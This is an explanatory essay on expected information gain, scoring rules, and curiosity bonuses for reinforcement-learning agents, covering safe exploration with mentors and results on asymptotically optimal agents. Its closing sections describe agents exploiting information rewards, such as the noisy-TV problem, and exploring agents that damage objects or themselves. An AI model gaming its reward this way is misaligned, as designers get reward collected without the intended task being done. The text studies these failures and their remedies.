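*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposes a measure of information for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. Expected information gain is nevertheless exactly the value of information for one decision, in which the agent reports a probability for each possible world and its payment depends on the probability it gave to the true one.

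### The logarithmic score

Let θ be the true world and *q* the distribution the agent announces. The logarithmic score pays log<sub>2</sub> *q*(θ). This is 0 if the agent was certain and right, −1 if it gave the truth a probability of 1/2, and minus infinity if it had ruled the truth out. An agent whose actual beliefs are *p* can expect

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\log_2 q(\theta) = -H(p) - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

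The divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when *q* = *p*. The agent therefore does best by announcing what it really believes, which makes this a proper scoring rule, and its expected score is then −*H*(*p*). The value of looking first is the expected score afterward minus the expected score now:

$$-H(\theta \mid o) - \big(-H(\theta)\big) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid o) = \mathbb{E}[IG]$$

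In the two-lever example, an agent that is 90% sure of the left lever expects a score of −0.469. The oracle would raise this to 0 and the 80% hint would raise it to −0.364, so the oracle is worth 0.469 and the hint 0.105, which are also their expected information gains in bits. The hint was worth nothing to an agent that only had to pull a lever, but a forecaster can always use it because any change in belief changes the best forecast.

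An agent rewarded only for information gain is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility depends only on how well it forecasts the world. Good's theorem applies to it, so expected information gain cannot be negative. Pettigrew presents a version of the theorem that Graham Oddie published in 1997, in which gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs.

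What such an agent wants to find out depends on what its forecast includes. Reading the ledger is worth 10 bits if the forecast includes the ledger's ten coin flips, and watching ten new bits on the screen is worth the same if the forecast includes every new bit that appears there.

DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, credits this equivalence to José Bernardo in 1979 and, before him, to Good in 1969. Others trace the idea to John Kelly in 1956. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves the equivalence for programs that choose which computation to run before returning an answer. Information gain is exactly the value of one more computation if the answer is a forecast scored with a logarithmic penalty for error, but not in general if the answer is a choice between actions.

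The equivalence also requires the agent's model to be right. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) warns that under a wrong model, an experiment can look highly informative but turn out not to be. Suppose the hint is really a coin toss, but the agent still believes it is right 80% of the time. Its beliefs will move by 0.148 bits on average, more than it expected, so a reward for information gain goes up. But if its initial 90% was well founded, its expected logarithmic score falls by 0.133 bits, because it is changing its forecast in response to noise. The reward doesn't reflect this loss because it compares only the agent's beliefs before and after the hint, whereas the score compares the forecast with the truth.

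### What one piece of news is worth

So far the value is an average over what the agent might observe. Once it has observed something, the obvious measure of how much it learned is the fall in its entropy, but this can be negative. A "right" hint raises the agent's entropy from 0.469 to 0.890 bits. DeGroot argues that such news is still informative, because it tells the agent that its earlier belief may have been misleading. He measures the value of news by how much better the agent's new choice is than its old one, as judged by its new beliefs. If *q* is the prior, *p* the posterior and *a*\*(*q*) the best act under *q*, this is

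$$d(p,q) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[u(a^*(p),\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\big[u(a^*(q),\theta)\big]$$

After the "right" hint, the agent expects its new forecast to score −0.890 and its old one to score −1.127. The value of the hint is the difference, 0.237 bits, which equals the information gain calculated earlier.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) uses this to grade the questions that language models ask. Given a larger question, such as whether the United States will invade Cuba, the model proposes a smaller one that should be settled within a month. The researchers then measure the divergence between the prediction market's probabilities for the larger question just before and just after the smaller one is answered. They see only one of the two possible answers, so they cannot calculate the expected value of any single question, but the average divergence over many questions is an unbiased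 estimate of their average expected value. The average fall in entropy would also be an unbiased estimate, though entropy would rise for some questions. The researchers call the result "value of information", which is accurate for someone deciding which forecast to announce under the logarithmic score.

### Other scores

The logarithmic score is one of many possible scores. DeGroot points out that any suitably regular convex function of the agent's beliefs is the best expected utility in some decision problem. *Informational Substitutes* similarly proves that every decision problem is equivalent to some proper scoring rule. The agent reports its beliefs, and its score is the utility it would get from the best decision under those beliefs. Choosing which lever to pull is therefore also a forecasting problem, with a crude score that the forecast affects only through which lever it favors.

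Here are three scores applied to the levers, with the agent still 90% sure of the left one. The quadratic score penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the truth.

| Score | Measure of uncertainty | Measure of information | Oracle | 80% hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | chance of pulling the wrong one | gain from switching levers | 0.1 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | entropy | divergence | 0.469 | 0.105 |
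| Quadratic | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | squared distance | 0.18 | 0.030 |

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show how these are related when there are only two possible worlds. Consider a bet that wins 1 − *r* if the left lever pays and loses *r* if it doesn't. The agent should accept if its confidence in the left lever is above *r*. Any decision problem values information in the same way as some collection of such bets. The lever decision has its only threshold at 50%. The quadratic score spreads the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithmic score weights them by

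$$\frac{1}{r(1-r)}$$

so that they crowd toward the two ends. The hint moves the agent from 90% to either 69% or 97%, so it is useful only for thresholds in between. If *r* is 0.95, for example, the agent would decline the bet now but accept it after a "left" hint, and hearing the hint first is worth 0.017.

An agent that receives a task reward plus η per bit of information gain faces two decisions: what to do and what to forecast. A source is worth its value for the task plus η times its expected information gain, so the bonus never makes a source less attractive. Conversely, *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that if one decision problem values all information at least as highly as a second, the first is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added.

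### Measures that match no decision

Some reasonable-looking measures of information do not give the value of news in any decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure does so if and only if it meets three conditions:

- news that leaves beliefs unchanged counts as 0;
- no news counts as less than 0;
- when an agent will observe two sources, the expected total is the same in either order.

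To prove that these conditions are sufficient, they construct a decision problem in which the agent announces a distribution and receives a penalty equal to the information it would gain by then learning the truth.

They also show that each such measure has exactly one matching measure of uncertainty, and that on average news reduces this uncertainty by as much as it provides information. The uncertainty in a belief is the amount of information the agent would expect from learning the whole truth:

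$$H(q) = \sum_\theta q(\theta)\, d(\text{certainty of } \theta,\; q)$$

Any concave function that is 0 at certainty can serve as *H*. The matching measure of information is how far the tangent to *H* at the prior lies above the curve at the posterior. For entropy this height is the divergence, and for 2*p*(1 − *p*) it is the squared distance. The average reduction in *H* equals the average of its matching measure, but generally not the average of another measure. For example, the hint reduces entropy by 0.105 bits on average, but it moves the agent's beliefs by an average squared distance of only 0.030.

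Plain distance, such as the absolute change in the probability of the left lever, fails the third condition. If the oracle comes first, it gives an expected change of 0.18 and the hint then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the hint gives 0.108 and the oracle adds 0.150, for a total of 0.258.

This matters if someone is paid by the measure. Frankel and Kamenica imagine a seller who reveals information over two periods and is paid in each according to how the buyer's beliefs change. A seller who has the oracle's answer and is paid by absolute change would release a noisy hint first and the answer second, since this raises the expected payment from 0.18 to 0.258. A seller paid by information gain expects 0.469 either way.

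They prove that the seller never benefits from delay if and only if the payment meets the three conditions. The proof assumes that payments are never negative and are 0 when beliefs do not change. Without the first assumption, paying the realized fall in entropy would also remove any benefit from delay, because the two payments always add up to the overall fall. But the seller would then owe the buyer money whenever news raised entropy. A payment rule can at best make the seller indifferent to timing, because any rule that gives a strict reason to reveal some information promptly also gives a strict reason to delay other information.

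### Adding up information over many steps

Expected information gains add up because each one is a fall in expected entropy. Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the agent's beliefs after *t* observations. Whatever the agent has seen and whichever action it takes next, its expected gain from that action is its current entropy minus its expected entropy afterward. Averaging over everything it might have seen and adding up *n* steps gives

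$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[IG_t] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbb{E}[H(p_{t-1})] - \mathbb{E}[H(p_t)]\Big) = H(p_0) - \mathbb{E}[H(p_n)] \;\le\; H(p_0)$$

The intermediate entropies cancel, and the inequality holds because entropy is never negative. An agent that starts uncertain about the levers and the ledger can expect to gain at most 10.469 bits from them, however long it investigates.

DeGroot proves the additivity for every measure of information that comes from a decision problem. This corrects the claim, which he found in Lindley's paper and others, that only the divergence has this property.

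Rewarding an agent for information gain at every step, without discounting, therefore gives it the same goal as rewarding it once at the end with the logarithmic score of its final forecast. The two expected totals differ only by *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>), which the agent cannot change. With discounting, the goals differ because the agent prefers to gain information early.

Researchers use the bound to limit how much an agent will explore. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an agent explores by letting a human mentor control an episode, with a probability at most proportional to the information it expects to gain. Each episode's expected information gain is therefore at least proportional to the square of that probability. Since the gains have a finite total, the squares do too, so the probability of exploring must approach zero. *Contextual Information-Directed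 Sampling* (2022) applies the same bound to information about the best policy. If there are *M* situations with *k* actions in each, the total information gain cannot exceed *M* log *k*.

The total information gain has a limit only if the set of possible worlds is fixed and its entropy is finite. There is no limit if the agent has to forecast each new bit on the screen, or the exact weighting of an unfamiliar coin.

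The bound also holds only on average. About 4% of the time, three independent hints come out "right", "left", "right". The agent's information gains then total 0.65 bits, although it started with only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the levers.

### More bits but less use

Bits measure how useful an observation is for one decision, so they can rank observations wrongly for another. Suppose the agent starts at even odds between the levers and can either hear the 80% hint or read a label. The label always names the paying lever, but it is illegible 60% of the time.

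| Source | Expected information gain | Value for pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 80% hint | 0.278 bits | 0.3 |
| Label | 0.4 bits | 0.2 |

With the hint, the agent pulls the right lever 80% of the time. With the label, it knows the right lever 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it succeeds 70% of the time. A forecaster prefers the label because the logarithmic score gives so much weight to bets with extreme thresholds, which only near-certainty can settle. The agent only needs to know which lever is more likely to be right.

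The label would provide more bits than the hint for any prior short of certainty, so changing the agent's initial beliefs would not correct the ranking. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that one source can carry more information than another for every prior and still be less useful for some decision.

Bits can also be about something that makes no difference to the decision. An example from the same paper works with the levers if we allow for the possibility that neither pays. Suppose the agent thinks that neither pays with probability 3/8, the left one with probability 3/8 and the right one with probability 1/4. It can consult one of two gauges, each of which shows high or low with equal probability:

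| Reading | Neither pays | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1, low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gauge 1, high | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Gauge 2, low | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Gauge 2, high | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Gauge 2 gives 0.66 bits on average and gauge 1 only 0.31. But gauge 1 raises the agent's chance of a payoff from 3/8 to 1/2, while gauge 2 leaves it at 3/8. Much of the information from gauge 2 is about whether either lever pays, and when neither does, the agent's choice doesn't matter.

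An agent that chooses the observation with the most bits can lose almost all the value it could have gained. Tuisov proves this by comparing a fair bit with a biased one. Suppose the agent, again 90% sure of the left lever, must pull a lever and also call a fair coin, with a prize of 0.001 for calling it correctly. It may look at the coin or consult the oracle, but not both. Looking at the coin gives 1 bit and is worth 0.0005, while consulting the oracle gives 0.469 bits and is worth 0.1. Shrinking the prize brings the value of looking at the coin as close to zero as we like, though it still gives 1 bit.

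There is a limit in the other direction. Tuisov also proves that a source with little information about what matters can have only limited value, if the possible losses are bounded. When utilities lie within a range of width *B*, a standard inequality named after Mark Pinsker gives

$$\text{Value of information} \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}[IG]}$$

with the information gain in bits. Because of the square root, a very small amount of information can still be worth a lot per bit. At even odds, a 51% hint gives only about 0.0003 bits but is worth 0.01, which is almost exactly the maximum. Halving its advantage over chance halves its value but cuts its information to a quarter. Whatever price a designer sets per bit, there is a weak enough hint that an agent pulling a lever would value more highly than an agent paid only for bits.

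The two rankings must agree when one source is above the other in the Blackwell order. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent definition of that order, published by DeGroot in 1962, in which the higher source reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure. These measures include entropy and the one that matches the agent's decision. If the label were legible 60% of the time, for example, an agent could guess at random whenever it was illegible and be right 80% of the time, as with the hint. The hint would then be a garbling of the label, so it could not be worth more than the label in any decision.

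## Where the two kinds of agent choose differently

An agent that maximizes task reward with optimal planning pays for information only if it expects to earn back the price. An agent that maximizes information gain alone would pay any price, because task reward means nothing to it. A third, mixed agent gets its task reward plus a bonus of *b* for each bit of information it gains. Here is what the four sources in the lever example are worth to each, with *b* = 0.05:

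| Source | Task reward only | Information gain only | Task reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: oracle | 0.10 | 0.469 bits | 0.123 |
| B: 80% hint | 0 | 0.105 bits | 0.005 |
| C: ledger | 0 | 10 bits | 0.50 |
| D: screen | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

The last row assumes that the agent is learning how the screen works, not collecting each random bit as a new fact.

If every source costs 0.2, the task agent buys nothing and pulls the left lever, with an expected payoff of 0.9. The mixed agent buys the ledger, which contains no information about the levers, and also pulls the left one. Its expected payoff is 0.7 after subtracting the ledger's cost. The information agent buys both the oracle and the ledger.

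Let *V* be what a piece of information is worth for the task, *IG* the expected information gain in bits, and *c* the task reward the agent gives up to get it. The task agent investigates when *V* is greater than *c*, and the mixed agent when *V* + *b*·*IG* is greater than *c*. Ties aside, the two therefore differ exactly when

$$V < c < V + b \cdot IG$$

An optimal planner's *V* already includes the information's full value for the task, now or later. Adding the bonus therefore counts useful information twice and also rewards useless information. That is why the mixed agent would buy the oracle at a price of 0.11, slightly more than it can earn back.

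### Irrelevant facts

If an observation is equally likely whatever the payoffs are, as in the ledger example, *V* is 0, and the mixed agent will give up as much as *b*·*IG* for it.

The same problem comes up in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label for it. A common method picks the examples that give the most information about the program's parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that this method ignores which inputs the program will be used on, so it tends to choose data of limited relevance. For example, it might choose photos of penguins for a program meant to identify garden birds. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead measured information about the program's future predictions, which improved those predictions across a range of datasets and models.

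The ledger eventually runs out of new information, but Lidayan and colleagues imagine a television with infinitely many channels, all different and all useless. If the mixed agent learned one bit per step from new channels, it would receive a reward of 0.05 per step forever, and would prefer watching to any task with a lower reward per step.

### Facts that cannot change the act

Information about the payoffs is also worthless to the task agent if it could never change what the agent does, as with the 80% hint.

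Tuisov gives a formula for this in the case of a program searching for a cheap solution. If the best solution so far costs *U*, finding out the cost *X* of another is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U - X,\, 0)]$$

Suppose a route planner has found a 40-minute route. A side road would take 45, 50, 55 or 60 minutes, all equally likely, so checking it gives 2 bits of information but saves no time. Another road would take either 36 or 44 minutes, with even odds. Checking it gives 1 bit but saves 2 minutes on average. An information agent that could check only one road would check the side road.

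### Sensitivity to stakes

Larger payoffs raise *V* but not the number of bits. With a prize of 1,000, the bonus adds only 0.02 to the oracle's value of 100, and the ledger is still worth 0.50 to the mixed agent. If the prize is only 0.1, the mixed agent would still give up 0.50 for the ledger, five times the prize. It prefers the ledger to an equally priced oracle unless the prize exceeds about 4.8.

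There is a limit to how much the bonus can cost. Let *R* be a plan's expected task reward and *I* its expected total information gain. The mixed agent chooses the plan with the highest *R* + *b*·*I*, so the task agent's plan cannot score higher by that measure. Rearranging gives

$$R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{mixed}} \;\le\; b\,(I_{\text{mixed}} - I_{\text{task}}) \;\le\; b\,H(p_0)$$

where *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>) is the agent's initial uncertainty. In the lever example, without the screen, this is 0.05 × 10.469, or about 0.52. That is more than half of a prize of 1, but negligible next to a prize of 1,000. With the endless television, there is no such limit.

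A foraging simulation also shows this insensitivity to stakes. In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that maximized reward with one that maximized information. Each agent had ten steps and two patches to choose between, one of which was better at any given time. At each step, the agent could look for evidence, which pointed to the better patch 75% of the time, or commit to a patch and receive a reward or a punishment. The better patch could change after a commitment.

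The reward agent became more willing to commit without looking when the researchers made the reward larger than the punishment, and less willing when they made the punishment larger. The information agent's behavior did not change in either case.

### Where the agents agree

The two agents behave alike when nearly everything unknown is relevant to the task. Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes, and an agent may ask three yes-or-no questions before opening one. To be certain of finding the prize, it must halve the remaining boxes with each question. These questions also give the most bits, so both agents ask them. But if only one question is allowed, the information agent still asks about four boxes, while the task agent has no reason to prefer four to one, since either question raises its chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4.

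In the foraging simulation, both agents committed at every step when the better patch rarely changed and the feedback was reliable, because committing then gave them more information than looking. They differed most when the feedback was reliable but the patches changed at a moderate rate. The reward agent's average earnings were typically higher by 25–33% of the reward for one correct choice, but the information agent's earnings varied less.

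When Barendregt and colleagues had both agents ignore the future, the information agent sometimes earned more than the reward agent, especially when the patches changed often or the feedback was unreliable. The reward agent never looked before committing, because looking brought no immediate reward.

An information bonus can therefore make up for poor planning. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, studies this in active inference, a theory of decision-making from neuroscience in which agents value both preferred observations and information gain. Wei shows that adding expected information gain to the reward of a naive agent, which plans as if future observations will never change its beliefs, can bring it closer to the Bayes-optimal agent. But the bonus is largest when the agent is uncertain, while an agent can generally expect more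 reward from the task when it is sure of the facts. Wei warns that the agent may become "distracted" from its task.

The right size for such a bonus depends on the problem. With γ = 0.95, the naive caterpillar stays on the weed because it values moving to the bush 140 less than staying. Its first bite on the bush would give it 0.469 bits. With a bonus of 320 per bit for that bite, it would value moving slightly more than staying, so it would move and match the expected task return of the Bayes-optimal plan. With γ = 0.5, the same bonus would also send it to the bush, but its expected task return would fall from 42 to 13.6.

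### When exploration stops

A task agent stops exploring when *V* falls below *c*. In the earlier choice between a sure arm and an uncertain one, a task agent with γ = 0.9 stops pulling the uncertain arm once failures outnumber successes by two. Another pull would lower its immediate reward by about 0.26 and yield 0.065 bits, so a bonus of about 4 per bit would offset that loss. After one more failure, the next pull would yield only 0.018 bits, and the bonus would have to be about 16 per bit.

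A mixed agent with a fixed bonus therefore explores longer than the task agent but, like the task agent, eventually switches to the sure arm if the uncertain arm is bad. The information agent never switches, because pulling the sure arm gives it no information. It keeps learning about the uncertain arm but never uses that knowledge to earn more.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example where the task agent's reason to explore almost disappears. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has value 1, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875.

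But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will ever give one falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will keep getting half of what it could.

### Damaging what is studied

The cost *c* includes anything the agent destroys or uses up by investigating. Suppose a sealed bottle of wine is worth 1 unopened and nothing once opened. The wine is equally likely to be any of eight vintages, and the only way to find out which is to open the bottle. The task agent leaves it sealed, while the information agent opens it and gains 3 bits. The mixed agent opens it only if *b* is above 1/3, so at 0.05 per bit it leaves the bottle sealed.

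An information agent has some reason to be careful. If it could learn 5 bits by watching how the sealed wine ages, it would do that before opening the bottle. But it takes care of the bottle only while there is more to learn from keeping it sealed.

Other exploration bonuses can have similar effects. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes agents that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations in video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, once an agent had collected all the task reward it knew how to get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, passing between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. This may be because such situations are hard to reach and so remained rare in the agent's experience.

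Lidayan and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that earns a bonus for varying its actions. If the bonus for overextending its joints exceeds the penalty for the damage, the robot has an incentive to destroy itself. They conclude that designers have to balance such a bonus against the size and frequency of the task rewards.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that it is dangerous to guarantee that an agent will eventually find the best policy. One might want this guarantee because a task agent may stop exploring while it is still wrong.

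An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment (one that a computer program could simulate), the value of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value available from its current position. These environments include ones where the rules suddenly change. Being caught in a trap does not count against the agent, because its policy is compared only with what is still possible from there.

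The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent can never get close to the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible only if:

- some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring;
- some computable course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε above 0.

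If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either eventually destroyed or permanently loses any such opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer seriously harm itself. They would not use the word for a chess program, which could never harm itself in the first place.

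The first step in proving the theorem is to show that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often if the opportunity keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries some course of action three times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. In a second environment, identical except that a fourth try would lead to the maximum reward forever, the agent would have the same experience because it never makes a fourth try. It would forever pass up a much better option there, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

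Some of those courses of action may be destructive. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. That version concerns opportunities that arise regularly.

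The theorem covers the general versions of Thompson sampling and BayesExp. It also covers Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more often when it expects to learn more. An agent that maximizes only information gain does not pursue task reward, so the theorem does not apply to it. It has its own reason to avoid destruction, because it can learn nothing more once destroyed, though the ability to modify itself complicates this.

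An optimal planner that maximizes task reward can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up on dangerous experiments. Similarly, one of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and accepted that he might be missing a great opportunity. Optimal planning still does not guarantee safety, because how much such an agent explores depends on its prior.

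A reader of Cohen's essay *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they don't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies too. The objection does show that the theorem depends on the range of environments considered. The theorem rules out guaranteed success in every computable environment, which a designer does not have to demand, but it does not show that every curious agent will destroy itself.

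### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It normally takes the action it expects to bring the most task reward, but sometimes lets a mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from this about the world and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to hand over control.

As with the mentored agent described earlier, the probability that the agent hands over control approaches zero. If its planning horizon is bounded, its performance also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The mentor does not have to be an expert, or even able to recognize dangerous actions, as long as it does not take them.

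In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, some squares had reward dispensers and others had traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose only about 7% of Mentee's actions.

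This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but the agent can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address this with an agent that believes a very large loss, −*L*, is possible, although its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long period of high rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a lot. With *L* = 100, an agent that expects 0.9 per step would reject a new plan that could earn 1 per step unless it thought the chance of getting −100 per step instead was below about 0.1%. The agent's belief therefore penalizes unfamiliar plans, which an exploration bonus would reward.

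A mentor takes over whenever this agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, so that the agent can learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent never causes a kind of event that a sufficiently short program could recognize before a mentor has caused it. This second guarantee doesn't cover complicated disasters. Mentors also remain involved for a long time. With γ = 0.9, the schedule in the proof still gives them nearly a fifth of the steps after a million steps.

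*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent's total loss of reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of time steps, even when some mistakes are permanent.

Good mentors may be expensive or unavailable. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a safe and known reward. If every situation it encounters is too unlike what it already knows, it has no safe way to find out whether acting would be better. Plaut proves that in this case the agent cannot guarantee that its total loss will grow more slowly than time.

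## How agents exploit information rewards

An agent exploits a reward when it collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted. It can exploit an information reward by watching noise, learning in small steps when it could learn more at once, or creating uncertainty in order to resolve it. A reward that prevents one of these exploits may still allow another.

### Watching noise

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can keep earning reward from irreducible noise, even with a perfect model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that such an agent would look for whatever has the highest entropy. Events that are not truly random can have the same effect if the agent's model is too weak to predict them or the agent cannot see enough of their causes.

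This is the noisy-TV problem, named after the television that changes channels at random, and Lidayan and colleagues classify it as reward hacking.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the problem appeared quickly, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). His remedy, also from 1991, was to reward decreases in the error instead. But *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) reports that there was still no computationally feasible way to measure these decreases.

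That paper's example is an agent watching moving leaves, whose exact motion it can never predict and has no reason to care about. Its proposed solution is to train a network to infer which action led from one observation to the next, and to reward only errors in predicting the features that this network uses. Errors in predicting the leaves then earn no reward, because the agent's actions do not affect them.

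Rewarding prediction error only on features the agent can influence fails if the agent can trigger random changes itself. Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with a task reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but it usually learned to reach it every time when they added a prediction-error bonus. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, even when the bonus was restricted to features the agent could influence.

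The television delayed these agents, but some eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues built this test because they had not seen the effect in their video game experiments.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to rewarding progress, with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent periodically retrains a network that predicts the next observation. A second network, *g*, learns to estimate how large the first one's errors were before its latest update. The reward for taking action *a* after observation *o* is

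$$r = g(o,a) - \log(\text{current squared error})$$

where *g* estimates the logarithm of the earlier error. If the squared error has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a random bit, the error stays near 0.25 before and after the update, so the reward is about 0.

Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, that the ideal version of this reward is at least a positive constant times the information gain, and is 0 exactly when the information gain is 0. They describe the reward as rising with information gain, but under this lower bound a less informative observation could still earn a higher reward.

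In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while a handwritten 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With a method that subtracts an estimate of the noise, they took about 400 steps to reach zero, and the method favored the random digits until then. A method that rewards observations that differ from earlier ones never stopped favoring the random digits.

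Hou and colleagues also used a version of the car task with an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured how many the agent visited:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

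Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most places when there was noise, but the other two methods explored more when there was none. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most places when one wall flickered at random (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation, an older bonus for unfamiliar situations, took 50 million.

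In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) define the reward as the current prediction error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the prediction network's errors just after each update.

They tested it on a 30-by-30 grid. Each square in the left half has a fixed image of 200 binary pixels, and each square in the right half shows a new random image on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps while its model learns to predict the image on each square. These are the model's final errors on the predictable half, averaged over five runs:

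| What the agent earns reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited positions | 5.59 |
| Unfamiliar images (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

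A model that gave every pixel even odds would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the predictable half. It stopped going there within the first few thousand steps. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps there, and the one that knew the true noise level spent 95%.

Agents rewarded for the fall in error after a single update did worse than agents that moved randomly. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in single observations, and Hou and colleagues prove that a reward based on a single earlier error can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Both methods therefore use a second network to estimate an average. Random movement is a strong baseline on this grid, which has no obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the critic in more complicated environments.

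### Learning in pieces

Viteri and colleagues study which rewards lead an ideal agent to the best evidence. In their alarm machine, inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing keeps the random display running. The alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing, a 25% chance of ringing at the first check, 12.5% at the second, and so on. After startup, the agent observes the display and the alarm in turn.

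If the agent earns reward for surprisal, inspection and play each give 2 bits on average at the first observation, because each produces one of four equally likely symbols. After that, each look at the display gives 1 bit in play mode and nothing after inspection. The alarm checks also give at least as much on average in play mode, because the agent knows less about whether the alarm will ring. Play therefore gives at least as much expected reward as inspection at every step, so the agent skips inspection whatever the discount factor.

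Several other rewards also lead the agent to skip inspection:

- a penalty equal to the probability the agent had given to what it then observed;
- a bonus for rarely seen symbols, if it is added up over 64 or more observations;
- empowerment, which measures in bits how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later.

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better here. Information gain, squared distance and absolute change all lead the agent to inspect, for every discount factor below 1. So does the Hellinger reward, which for a prior *q* and a posterior *p* is

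$$\sum_\theta \left(\sqrt{p(\theta)} - \sqrt{q(\theta)}\right)^2$$

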